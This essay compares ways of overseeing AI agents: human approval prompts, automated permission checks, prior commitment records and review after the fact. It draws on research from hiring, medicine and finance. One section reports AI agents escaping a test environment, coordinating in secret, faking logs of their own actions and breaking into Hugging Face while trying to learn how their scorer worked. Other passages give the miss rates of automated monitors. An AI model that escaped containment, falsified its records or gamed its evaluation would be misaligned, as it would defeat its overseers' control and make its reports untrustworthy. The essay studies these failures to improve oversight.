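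Warning people about threats helps, but apparently not enough. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* analyses 409,000 decisions from a browser game whose players knew they were looking for threats. The average player missed one in three. About a third of the commands were dangerous, far more than in ordinary work, the players were under time pressure, and the developer doesn't present the game as an academic study. Still, 64.7% of players approved a command called "npm run analyze" although the log just above it showed that the command would send data to an outside server.

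*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists ways to keep reviewers alert, including deliberate friction and rotation between tasks. It also recommends that nobody approve an output they benefit from. In the invoice run, that would rule out a manager who wants the payments finished by morning.

### Why people reject plans but approve prompts

According to Anthropic, people in ordinary use of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. The figures show that users will say no to the agent, but they may not show that people exercise more judgement when asked earlier and at a higher level. Much like a commitment written before the run, a plan is also in plain language and comes when changing course is easy.

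But plans and prompts differ in more than timing. A plan contains more that a user might dislike, so the user may reject it for being clumsy or missing a requirement, without seeing any danger. Most individual commands are safe. If 3% of commands and 39% of plans deserved a refusal, perfectly attentive users would produce these same figures. The test with planted commands makes it implausible that users pay perfect attention to prompts, but there is no matching test for plans. A fairer comparison would hide the same dangerous step in a plan for half the testers and in a prompt for the rest.

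*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of timing. Its model schedules checks by comparing the time each one takes with the time lost redoing work after an unnoticed error. In a study of 48 people supervising agents that made mistakes, 81% preferred these intermediate checks to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.54% less time. Because the study compared the checks with one late check and measured time, it supports a few well-placed approvals but doesn't show that they catch more dangerous actions.

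A user could turn an accepted plan into a prior commitment by giving the text to someone else and agreeing to answer for departures from it.

### Approving only rare, irreversible actions

Defenders of approval can reply that these failures come from asking about every action. Anthropic's usage research, as reported by the software company Cosmic, found that only 0.8% of agents' actions appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that asked only about irreversible actions would ask about eight in every 1,000, few enough for a person to read properly. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as a limited budget and argues that a reviewer who answers five requests may stop an attack that another reviewer approves after three hundred. Its results come from modelling, not experiments on people. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds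 that attackers could deliberately wear reviewers down.

The UT Austin slides sort effects by consequence and reversibility. Applied to the finance office, their scheme looks roughly like this:

| Effect | Example | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Look up an invoice | Automatic, with limited access |
| Private and reversible | Draft a payment list | Automatic, with a record of changes |
| Shared and reversible | Put the draft in a team folder | Notify colleagues |
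| Consequential outside the office | Pay a supplier | A human approves the exact payment |
| Irreversible or destructive | Delete the ledger | Two people approve |

Everything the invoice agent does falls in the fourth row, so the manager would still face 400 requests. To reduce them, the manager needs a narrower rule, perhaps one that requires approval only above 5,000 euros or for a new payee. The manager has to set that rule before the run, and once the finance director can hold the manager to it, it is a prior commitment about which actions need approval. The rule resembles the escalation conditions in a normative agenda, and like them it will miss cases that nobody foresaw.

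*AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon Web Services (AWS), recommends using fixed rules to sort actions by risk, because text that misleads an agent could also cause a language model to rate an action as low-risk. If nobody answers an approval request in time, the system should usually block the action. AWS also allows standing grants, where a reviewer approves a pattern once and later actions that match it go through. It acknowledges that the human judgement then happens when the grant is made rather than when the agent acts, and asks operators to keep grants narrow and revocable.

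People often write such grants far too broadly. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off, and that many users allow every command that begins with "python", which allows almost anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents damaging files. User review contributed to the damage in 105 of them, and the user had turned on automatic approval in 80. Salerno and colleagues warn that inferring a rule from past clicks is risky too. A third of their respondents admitted to growing less careful over time, so a long run of approvals may reflect tiredness.

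*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared approving each action with setting rules in advance. The 113 participants, none with a software background, supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. People who approved each action blocked 59.6% of the seven. Those who first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action blocked about 40%. This is limited evidence for approval, because 114 of the 140 rules were "ask", and the rule-setters then approved two thirds of the unwanted actions referred to them. For private data, "never" would have blocked every unwanted action and no necessary one, yet only 10 of the 35 rule-setters chose it. No real money or data was at stake, and the experiment doesn't show why the rule-setters approved so many unwanted actions.

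An "ask" rule commits the operator to reviewing the action, but not to a particular answer. The manager could also commit in advance to who will answer and how quickly, and to treating silence as a refusal. If the manager listed grounds for refusal, such as undelivered goods, a later reviewer could check the answer against them.

### Letting software approve instead

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that replaces most of the human's approval decisions. Reads and edits inside the project folder go through automatically, and a second language model judges most other actions. This second model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't sway it. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, a human decides instead if one is available.

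In Anthropic's earlier tests, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases where the agent had overstepped. In most of the misses it examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a request to clean up a set of code changes doesn't authorise overwriting the project's history. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested an earlier version of auto mode on requests deliberately vague about scope or risk, and it missed 81.0% of the actions that went too far. Over a third of all actions in their test were edits inside the project, which the model never reviewed.

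OpenAI's equivalent for Codex reviews only actions that would leave a restricted workspace. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) illustrate its use with 10,000 actions. Of these, 720 needed review, the reviewing agent refused seven, and three ended with a question to a human. Auto-review caught 90.3% of synthetic cases of overreach, but Trębacz and colleagues warn that it can be misled and does not guarantee security.

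A human who uses auto mode has committed to a policy and to trusting software to apply it. Operators can specify which systems to trust, which actions to block and which exceptions to allow. An operator who writes these terms and shows them to others has made a prior commitment, but one who accepts the defaults has adopted Anthropic's policy, quite possibly without reading it. The terms bind the operator only loosely, because a user can normally leave auto mode with a keystroke and run a forbidden command by hand.

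Clear terms should help the automated check make fewer mistakes about consent, because "never overwrite shared history" leaves less to infer than "clean this up". The terms must also set the limits of the software's authority. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and an operator who follows that advice must decide before the run which changes are high-stakes.

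## The case for reviewing after the agent has acted

Reviewing an agent's work afterwards lets people judge it when they know how it turned out, whereas prior commitment and approval both require them to judge it beforehand. Operators run their agents as they see fit, and if the work harms someone, they have to explain themselves, pay for the damage, or both. People treat most everyday work this way. A plumber doesn't file a plan before fixing a tap, but pays for the damage if the flat below floods.

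The main advantage of reviewing afterward is that the reviewer has more information. At six in the evening, the finance manager has a list of 400 invoices and some guesses about what could go wrong. By morning, a reviewer can use the payment log, the bank's responses and perhaps a complaint from a supplier.

Review can also take less work. In *Prior Regulation versus Post Liability* (1977), the economist Donald Wittman compared monitoring inputs, such as a driver's speed, with monitoring outputs, such as collisions. Monitoring inputs means watching everybody, including the great majority who will never hurt anyone, while monitoring outputs means looking only at cases that went wrong, which saves more work the rarer the harm is. Suppose the manager needs half an hour to write and agree a commitment record, and the agent runs on 250 nights a year. The records then take 125 hours a year. If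 the agent causes one serious failure every two years, and each takes 40 hours to investigate, review averages 20 hours a year. This comparison somewhat overstates the saving, because the manager could reuse one night's record the next, and the company has to keep logs every night even if nobody reads them.

### Shavell's four considerations

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984), the standard economic treatment, compares safety rules, which an authority imposes before any harm occurs, with liability, which makes people pay for harm afterwards. The choice depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

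Liability works well where the people who run an activity understand it better than any authority could. The finance manager, for example, knows which suppliers send sloppy invoices, and no regulator does. With AI agents, this knowledge is split between the operator, who knows the job, and the provider, who knows the model, and neither can reliably predict what the agent will do. This argument for liability is also weaker against prior commitments than against regulation, because the operator writes the commitment and can include what they know.

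The case for rules set in advance is stronger when the operator couldn't pay for the harm an agent might cause. A freelancer with modest savings can give an agent access to a client's entire customer database, and the damage could far exceed what the freelancer owns. A large AI company could pay for most harms, so this argument applies to it less often.

The chance that those responsible will never be sued also favours rules. If an agent overcharges 10,000 customers by two euros each, few will notice and none will hire a lawyer. Other people may suffer a serious loss but be unable to trace the agent to anyone.

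Liability usually costs less to run because, as Wittman argues, courts deal only with harms that have happened. This advantage shrinks if each case is very expensive to investigate, as cases involving agents can be.

Shavell thought that actual law broadly followed this pattern, leaving typical accidents mainly to liability and directly restricting serious hazards to health or the environment. AI agents can create both kinds of risk. A duplicate payment to a supplier resembles an ordinary accident, but an agent that attacks other companies' computers creates a risk more like pollution, because it could harm many victims and cause losses that few operators could cover.

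### An operator with 100,000 euros and a harm of 1,000,000

Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, analysed how the chance of escaping suit and the inability to pay weaken the incentive to take care. In simplified form, let x be what an operator spends on care, p(x) the remaining probability of harm, h the size of the harm, y the operator's assets and q the probability that the victims sue and win. The best level of care for everyone together minimises

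x + p(x) · h

but the operator's own expected cost is

x + q · p(x) · min(h, y)

because nobody can collect more than the operator has. Take an operator with assets of 100,000 euros whose agent could cause a loss of 1,000,000, and assume for now that victims always sue and win.

| Spent on care (euros) | Chance of harm | Expected cost to everyone | Expected cost to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
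| 0 | 5% | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 3% | 31,000 | 4,000 |
| 6,000 | 1% | 16,000 | 7,000 |
| 15,000 | 0.5% | 20,000 | 15,500 |

The operator should spend 6,000 euros but does best by spending 1,000, which leaves the chance of harm three times as high. An operator with a million euros would face the full loss and so would spend 6,000. If the poorer operator's victims win only 40% of the time, it does best by spending nothing, which costs it 2,000 euros on average, compared with 2,200 if it spends 1,000.

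Real operators may be more careful than the one in this example, because they fear losing everything they own or worry about their reputation. The example also ignores insurance. Still, a bigger court award would not change this operator's choice, since the operator could not pay the smaller one.

A rule requiring 6,000 euros' worth of care would solve the problem if the authority knew the right figure. If it overestimated the danger and demanded 15,000, the total expected cost would be 20,000, which is worse than the ideal but much better than 31,000. Shavell concluded that neither method is necessarily better and that using both is generally best. A required minimum reaches operators who could not pay damages, and liability gives those who can pay a reason to do more than the minimum when they know their own work is unusually risky.

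### Logs, attribution and reasons

Holding an operator liable requires finding out what the agent did, who was responsible for it, and what that person knew at the time. The agent's own report is not enough, because agents sometimes describe unfinished work as complete.

*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) argues that people are entitled to a full record of every action an agent takes on their computer, and presents PunkGo, a program that keeps one. PunkGo computes a short code from each log entry, combines the codes in pairs, and repeats the pairing on the results until a single code represents the whole log. Any change to an entry changes the final code. To show that one entry belongs to a log of 10,000, PunkGo needs to supply only one code for each round of pairing, which comes to 14 codes of 32 bytes, or 448 bytes in total.

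PunkGo protects this record against the agent but not against the computer's owner, who can stop the program, edit the stored entries and rebuild the codes. The owner has the strongest motive to do this when the operator's own conduct is under review. A log is therefore much better evidence if someone else regularly receives the final code. Even an untouched log covers only the actions that pass through the program.

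Attribution requires a link from each action to an agent, and from the agent to a person or organisation. Hu and colleagues' record of who contributed what is meant to provide these links. But a name attached to an action can be misleading. In *Where Accountability Lives*, Farrag and Saber (2026) examined the documentation of four coding agents and 18 policy documents from seven providers. The terms require the user to check the agent's output, yet Farrag and Saber found no documented record that would show the user had done so. An approval shows that somebody with the authority to approve did so, but not what they understood. The terms for Cursor, one of the four agents, make the user responsible for evaluating suggestions, while its documentation describes a product that evaluates them itself and records the result as an approval. A reviewer who found that approval a year later might easily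 mistake it for a human judgement.

The record therefore also needs to include the operator's reasons, written down before the outcome is known. If the finance manager explains a raised payment limit only after a supplier complains, the explanation is worth much less.

Long logs also have to be readable. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses a language model and fixed checks to turn a log into a step-by-step report. The method splits the user's goal into separate requirements. At each step it compares what the agent treats as settled with what the log supports, and it keeps the agent's own notes apart from evidence returned by outside tools. If the invoice agent pays a bill as though it had found the matching purchase record, but nothing in the log shows a match, the report flags a mismatch. If the only support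 is the agent's own remark that the records match, the method labels the step "self grounded" and does not count it as a mismatch, so an auditor would want to check those steps too. In human and automated evaluations, these reports were more faithful to the log than those from a language model simply asked to write a report. The method does not judge whether the agent's final answer was right, and it assumes that the log is sound.

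### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two accounts appeared on the same day in August, a 37-page report by OpenAI and a 91-page outside analysis (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). For the outside analysis, investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, worked at OpenAI for six days and had access to about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

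OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must exploit a specified weakness in a piece of software. The instructions limited agents to that weakness and told them that any other approach would fail. By mistake, perhaps 30 to 40% of the targets could not be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to take part in the attack.

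The instructions dealt with how an agent could solve its own task. As the Californian broadcaster KQED put it, the models "were told to hack" but nobody told them to break into another company. Much of the behaviour that Wijk and colleagues found would have been even harder to anticipate when writing instructions. Agents assigned work to one another, and some ruined their own chances of passing to gather information for the group. At least a fifth showed a clear interest in falsifying the record of their own actions, because they wrongly believed that the automated scorer would check how they had reached the answer. The agents also recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined in regardless, so another instruction might have made little difference.

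The investigation also changed the explanation of why the attack happened. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* gives OpenAI's account from July, that the agents wanted to steal solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, and that many of them were already sure their task had no solution. An operator who rewrote the rules in July would probably have focused on protecting the answers, and might have overlooked the impossible tasks that led the agents to look for ways to cheat. This is good evidence for review, because nobody could have learned this from a document written before the run.

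The investigators used about 400,000 dollars' worth of model access, which OpenAI supplied free, and they estimate that their data covered a little over 90% of the relevant agent activity. At least 96 of the records contained actions that agents had successfully faked. The fakes they found were small and obvious tests, but better fakes would have been harder to find. The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of it to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that carried out the attack. This model made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and it tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case it summarised a deceptive act without making clear that the act was deceptive.

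OpenAI decided which dates the investigation would cover and could remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. The agreed questions did not cover how good OpenAI's safeguards were or how well it planned to fix them. Wijk and colleagues could therefore explain in detail what the agents did, but not whether OpenAI had taken enough care, which a court would need to know.

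### What California alleges was foreseeable

California took up that question when it sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped the test environment and were misusing other parties' resources. It also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled on these claims. *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) reports that OpenAI replied that it had improved safety since the summer, which does not address what it should have expected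 in July.

One of the investigators, by contrast, titled her commentary *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She and the state may not disagree, because whether the event was foreseeable depends on how one describes it. It is fairly easy to foresee that agents with hacking skills might escape weak containment, and OpenAI had told the public that it guarded against this. Hardly anyone would have predicted that hundreds of agents would organise themselves to investigate a scoring check that did not exist. An operator can reasonably commit to containing its agents without knowing how they might escape. The break-in therefore supports reviewing incidents afterwards to learn how things fail, but it gives operators little excuse for having promised nothing about containment.

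### Hindsight and outcome bias

Anyone who asks in November what was foreseeable in July already knows what happened. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible outcomes. People who did not know the result gave a British victory about a one-in-three chance. Those told that the British had won put the chance at more than half, and those told that the Gurkhas had won gave that result higher odds. They were largely unaware that knowing the outcome had changed their estimates. In another experiment, people who tried to answer as if they did not know the outcome still overestimated what they would have known.

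In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey found a related error that persists even when people know the odds. They gave readers descriptions of decisions, such as a surgeon's choice to operate, with all the relevant information the surgeon had. Readers rated the same thinking as better when the patient lived than when the patient died, although those who were asked said that outcomes should not count.

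Both errors would hurt a careful operator who was unlucky. If the manager has good reasons to accept a 1% risk of a bad payment and the bad payment is made, a reviewer may see the risk as obvious and the manager as reckless. The same bias helps a careless manager whose agent happens to cause no trouble.

Strict liability avoids part of the problem, because operators pay regardless of fault and the court doesn't have to decide what they should have foreseen. Otherwise the best protection is evidence from before the harm. Some exists in the OpenAI case, where Wijk and colleagues note OpenAI's own statements that agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May, and that a model first gained administrator access to an internal system on 26 June. If OpenAI's staff knew this at the time, California's claim doesn't depend much on hindsight, but if they pieced it together only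 after the attack, the state has to argue that they should have been looking.

### Irreversible harm

A review can help the people hurt by the first failure only by getting them compensation, and money can't make up for some losses. The bank may be able to recover a mistaken payment, but nobody can make the readers of a leaked manuscript forget it. The lessons from a review are also useful only if there is a next time. The investigator who was surprised by the attack called it a warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Waiting for results is sensible when an agent sorts invoices into folders, but unwise when a single failure could be fatal or cost more than the operator owns.

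### Agreeing on the review before the run

A review also needs a standard to judge against, and the operator's earlier statements may be the best one available. The California Attorney General accuses OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies and of misleading the public with assurances of strict control and constant oversight. The state can quote these assurances because OpenAI made them before the attack. But their vagueness weakens them as a standard, since lawyers could argue at length about whether monitoring was "robust".

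Supporters of prior commitment can therefore accept nearly all of the case for review. Judging the log against the commitment record also applies Shavell's advice to use rules and liability together, but it requires proof that the operator wrote the record before the run.

Operators can also commit to the review itself, which they can properly promise because it is their own conduct. OpenAI agreed the terms of the outside investigation on 29 July, 16 days after the end of the period it covered, when the company already had a good idea of what the investigators might find. One critic, commenting on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the US board that investigates transport accidents. METR itself has proposed that AI companies log such incidents systematically and have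 the most serious ones investigated in depth, ideally by independent researchers. Evidence may also need protection before anyone sues. Fifteen state attorneys general formally demanded that OpenAI preserve it, as Park reported in *15 Republican State Attorneys General Issue Preservation Demand to OpenAI*. California now accuses the company of withholding details of other incidents.

For the invoice run, a few extra lines in the commitment record would be enough. Under them, the bank sends its own list of payments directly to the finance director, and the company keeps the agent's log for a year. If any supplier loses more than 5,000 euros, the finance director chooses the reviewer, and the manager has no say in what the reviewer may read.

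## Whether committing in advance changes how people behave

The extra lines in the invoice manager's record help only if the manager still follows them when an unpaid supplier calls. Baum and colleagues hold that an agenda binds the operator as much as it binds the agent, but that is a claim about operators' obligations, which people often fail to meet. There is little direct evidence on how operators of AI agents behave after committing themselves, although one experiment from August 2026 comes close to providing it. There is more evidence from hiring, medical research and share dealing, where researchers have compared people's decisions with their earlier commitments.

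### Rules that left the decision open

In Yan's experiment, people who set rules beforehand blocked fewer of a simulated agent's unwanted actions than people who reviewed each action. But most of the 140 rules were "ask", which committed the people who set them to very little. Only 26 settled a question in advance, ten with "allow" and 16 with "never", so the result doesn't show that committing beforehand makes people careless.

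The 26 "never" rules covered 46 unwanted actions and blocked 31 of them (67%). The "ask" rules covered 199, and participants blocked 66 of those (33%). Cautious people were probably more likely to choose "never", which makes those rules look more effective than they were. The "never" rules also blocked 11 actions that the task required.

Rule-setters approved 66.8% of the unwanted actions they saw, compared with 40.3% for participants who reviewed every action by hand, and the difference went the same way for all seven actions. When the agent asked to read private messages, 17 of 23 rule-setters agreed, against 12 of 34 in the other group. Part of this is selection, because ten rule-setters had chosen "never" for private information and so never saw the request. But selection probably isn't the whole explanation, because even if all ten would have refused, about half of the rule-setters (17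 of 33) would have agreed, still a higher share than in the other group. Perhaps people who have just written a rule feel that they have dealt with the matter, but the experiment can't confirm that.

Before the simulated day, participants had also said how they would want an assistant to handle particular actions. In 56 cases, a participant answered "never" about an unwanted action, then set an "ask" rule for that kind of action, and later encountered that action. They approved it in 24 of those cases. Yan describes this as a gap between having a preference and committing to it. Participants who set rules felt as much in control as the others.

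Participants gave their rules only to software, and no one asked them to explain themselves if they didn't keep to them. The experiment therefore tests how well people bind themselves through settings, and it can't show what further effect a promise to a finance director would have had.

### Hiring criteria fixed before anyone knows the applicant

Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen (2005), in *Constructed Criteria*, tested whether people adjust their standards to suit a result they already favour. Participants assessed applicants for jobs with a strong gender stereotype, such as police chief. The applicant was a man or a woman, and had either street experience or a good formal education. Participants changed their view of what the job required, giving more weight to whichever credentials an applicant of the preferred sex had, but they did not misjudge the credentials themselves. In one experiment,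 some participants had to settle the criteria before they learned the applicant's sex, and in that group the discrimination disappeared.

This is good evidence about cause, because the experimenters controlled when people committed. It also suggests that an invoice manager who calls 391 payments out of 400 a good night could sincerely believe that the share paid was always what mattered. In the same way, the participants presumably believed that police chiefs need whatever the man had.

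The finding applies less well to a manager who already knows the agent. Participants could not tailor their criteria because they did not know whom the criteria would favour. After fifty nights, the manager knows that the agent tends to skip invoices in foreign currencies, and could write a test of success that counts only payments in euros. Participants also had little time to abandon their criteria and nothing to gain from doing so, whereas a manager whose bonus depends on the result has a motive to abandon them and all night to do it.

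### Heart trials before and after registration

Medical researchers face a similar temptation over a longer period. A trial of a heart drug might measure deaths, strokes, blood pressure and the width of an artery. If the researchers choose the main measure afterwards, they have a good chance of finding one that improved. With ten unrelated measures, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. To prevent this, researchers now preregister their trials by filing a dated public entry beforehand that names the primary outcome, the measure by which they will judge the treatment.

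*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials were registered in advance, and none of the earlier ones were.

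Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary one. Without the registry, researchers could have presented that measure as their main result, and about half of these trials might have counted as successes, which is close to the old rate.

Registration began for every trial at once, so any other change around 2000 could explain the drop just as well. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out some alternatives. Researchers compared the treatment with a placebo about as often before 2000 as after, and company funding, which was common in the later trials, would normally push results towards success. But ordinary heart care had improved, which left less for a new treatment to add. The Institute had also become directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had started most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and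 Irvin do not claim that registration caused the change, and 55 trials are too few to support that claim.

Deaths provide a rough check because researchers have little room to redefine them. Five of the earlier trials found a significant reduction in deaths and at most one of the later trials did, but that difference could be due to chance. The lack of a clear difference is roughly what one would expect if registration mainly stopped researchers from choosing their measure afterwards, but the numbers are too small to tell whether it did.

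The trials suggest that operators who choose the test of success after the agent has finished can make its work look much more successful than it otherwise would. They offer no evidence that writing the test beforehand improves the agent's work.

### Outcomes switched in five leading journals

Registration doesn't stop researchers from ignoring what they registered. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They compared each report with the plan the researchers had made before starting, and wrote to the journals about the 58 of 67 trials where the two differed without explanation. The researchers correctly reported 76% of their planned primary outcomes and 55% of their secondary ones. They also added 365 outcomes without identifying them as new, more than five per trial.

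Not all of this switching was spin, since researchers often learn during a trial that a planned measure was a poor choice, and the reporting guidelines allow them to change it if they say so. Goldacre and colleagues did this themselves when they added two measures at the end of their project. But they also cite an earlier review in which switching favoured statistically significant results in about half the trials checked for this. *Funding source and primary outcome changes in clinical trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that trials whose registered primary outcome had changed were more likely to report a significant primary outcome.

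The journals had publicly backed the guidelines but did little to enforce them. They published 23 of the 58 letters, and two of the five journals published none. Editors at *Annals of Internal Medicine* wrote that pre-specification is "not an altar at which to worship", which would be a fair objection to a ban on all changes. The *New England Journal of Medicine* said that interested readers could compare the documents themselves. That comparison took Goldacre and colleagues one to seven hours per trial. For one trial, they found three different sets of planned outcomes in two registries and a protocol (the full written plan).

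Primary outcomes were reported most accurately where the original plan was easiest to find. The *New England Journal* had a public pre-trial protocol for 86% of its trials, and its reports gave 96% of primary outcomes correctly. The figures for *JAMA* were 54% and 82%, and for *The Lancet* 13% and 71%. The other two journals had no such protocols, and their reports gave 44% and 25% of primary outcomes correctly. This is only five journals, one of them with three trials, and the pattern does not hold for secondary outcomes. Where no protocol was public, the checkers also had to rely on registry entries, which editors called out of date. Still, it is at least plausible that authors take more care when their plan is published alongside their article.

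An operator's commitment record could easily have as little effect as a trial registry entry that nobody reads. The money limits should work better because software checks them. A promise to give small suppliers priority is more like a registered trial outcome, because someone would have to determine which suppliers are small, which invoices were competing for the money, and how the agent handled them.

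### Executives who schedule their share sales

US executives who sell their company's shares under a trading plan are closer to the position of an agent's operator, because they write instructions in advance and someone else carries them out. Executives may not trade while they know something important that the public doesn't, and they nearly always know something. Since 2000, Rule 10b5-1 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has let them sell under a written plan that they adopt when they have no such information. In the plan, the executive tells a broker how many shares to sell, and on what dates or above what price. If anyone later accuses the executive of insider trading, the plan is a defence, even if the executive had learned bad news by the day of the sale.

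A large gap in the original rule let executives cancel a plan at any time, even because of inside information. *Gaming the System* (Larcker, Lynch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a drug company executive who benefits whether a trial's results are good or bad, without breaking any promise. The executive schedules a sale for shortly before the results come out. If they learn that the results are good, they cancel the sale and sell later at a higher price. If the results are bad, they leave the plan alone and the broker sells before the price falls.

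Jagolinzer (2009), in *SEC Rule 10b5-1 and Insiders' Strategic Trade*, found that executives with trading plans sold after their companies had done well and before the companies did badly, and did better from this timing than colleagues who traded without plans. Executives adopted a substantial share of new plans shortly before bad news, and early cancellations tended to come before performance improved.

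Larcker and colleagues later obtained data on 20,595 plans that executives had used between 2016 and 2020 to sell shares worth $105 billion. About 14% of the plans began selling within 30 days of adoption, and 1% on the same day. When the first sale came within 30 days, the share price underperformed its industry by 2.5% over the next six months, so an average sale of $1.9 million avoided a loss of roughly $47,500. The figure was 1.5% for first sales between 30 and 60 days after adoption. After 60 days the advantage disappeared, except in plans with a single sale, about half of the total, which avoided losses regardless of the wait. Plans that an executive adopted and used before the next earnings announcement also did suspiciously well.

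We can't tell from these averages whether any particular executive cheated. Other researchers found that sales under plans were less opportunistic than sales outside them, so even the loose version of the rule may have done some good. But hardly anyone could check a plan. Companies did not have to publish them. Of the forms that mentioned a plan, executives filed 99% on paper, and the SEC kept those in a reading room and destroyed them after 90 days.

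### The conditions the SEC added in 2022

In December 2022 the SEC tightened the rule, and the changes took effect early the next year. Kim, Kim and Rajgopal (2025), in *Insider Trading After the 2022 Rule 10b5-1 Amendment*, list the new conditions:

- Officers and directors must wait at least 90 days after adopting or changing a plan, and until two business days after the company has filed its financial report for that quarter.
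- They may not run overlapping plans, and may use a single-sale plan only once in 12 months.
- They must certify that they have no inside information and are acting in good faith, and must go on acting in good faith while the plan runs.
- The company must disclose when they adopt, change or end a plan.

Across 174,634 sales between 2021 and 2024, the share of plan sales that came within 90 days of adoption fell from 31.1% to 1.7%. In the later period, shares did 1.9 percentage points better over the 30 days after executives sold them, so the sellers were avoiding smaller losses. Executives also became less likely to sell under a plan just before disappointing earnings. The market fell during part of the earlier period and mostly rose in the later one, which could explain some of these results. Kim and colleagues therefore compared plan sales with sales outside plans in the same market, and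 the plan sales improved more.

Executives who had previously sold soon after adopting a plan made fewer plan sales, and they did not replace them with sales outside the plan, which stayed at about the same number. Those other sales still showed signs of inside knowledge, though. Executives can also still cancel a plan, and share prices tended to rise after they ended one early. Companies have to disclose a cancellation only in their next quarterly or annual report, and Kim and colleagues suspect that faster disclosure would deter more of these cancellations.

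A 90-day wait would be impractical for an agent that runs tonight. The wait is meant to let the executive's inside knowledge go stale before the plan takes effect, and an operator can get some of that benefit by agreeing terms well before the run. If the finance manager and the finance director agree standing terms at the start of the quarter, the manager can't fit them to the invoices in tonight's queue. The manager's inside knowledge is also much less valuable than an executive's, so the pressure to cheat should be lower in most runs. The pressure may be just as high at a company whose agent is about to produce a result that investors are waiting for.

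### Persisting with a failing plan

Holding people to an early choice can also do harm. In Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), 240 business students played an executive giving $10 million in research money to one of two divisions. Half made the choice themselves, and the rest learned that a predecessor had made it. Each student then read that the chosen division had done either well or badly, and divided another $20 million between the two divisions. Students whose own choice had failed gave that division about $13 million, while the other three groups gave the previously chosen division between $8 million and $10 million. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment, a term unrelated to the escalation conditions that make an agent stop.

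The students were spending imaginary money on a decision they had made minutes earlier, so the effect may not be the same size in a real workplace, but the manager of the invoice agent is in the same situation. When the agent stops after three mismatches, the manager who decides whether to restart it also chose it, wrote the terms and told the finance director that the terms were sound. Staw's result suggests that a colleague with no stake in the original decision would be more willing to leave the agent off.

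A commitment can also specify when to abandon it. In *Deescalation Strategies*, Simonson and Staw (1992) tested ways to stop people from pouring more money into a losing choice. One that helped was having them set a minimum target beforehand and agree to change course if they missed it. An escalation condition does much the same thing. The manager in effect decides at six in the evening, before there is any failure to defend, that three mismatches are too many. The danger of persisting with a failing method is therefore greatest for an operator who has committed to it without specifying when to give it up.

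### Explaining oneself to an audience

People who commit to something in advance can usually expect to have to explain themselves later, and psychologists have studied the effects of that expectation separately. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, reviewed several decades of experiments and found that expecting to justify a judgement improves it only under fairly narrow conditions. People think hardest when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience is well informed, cares about accuracy, asks how they reached the decision and has a legitimate reason to ask.

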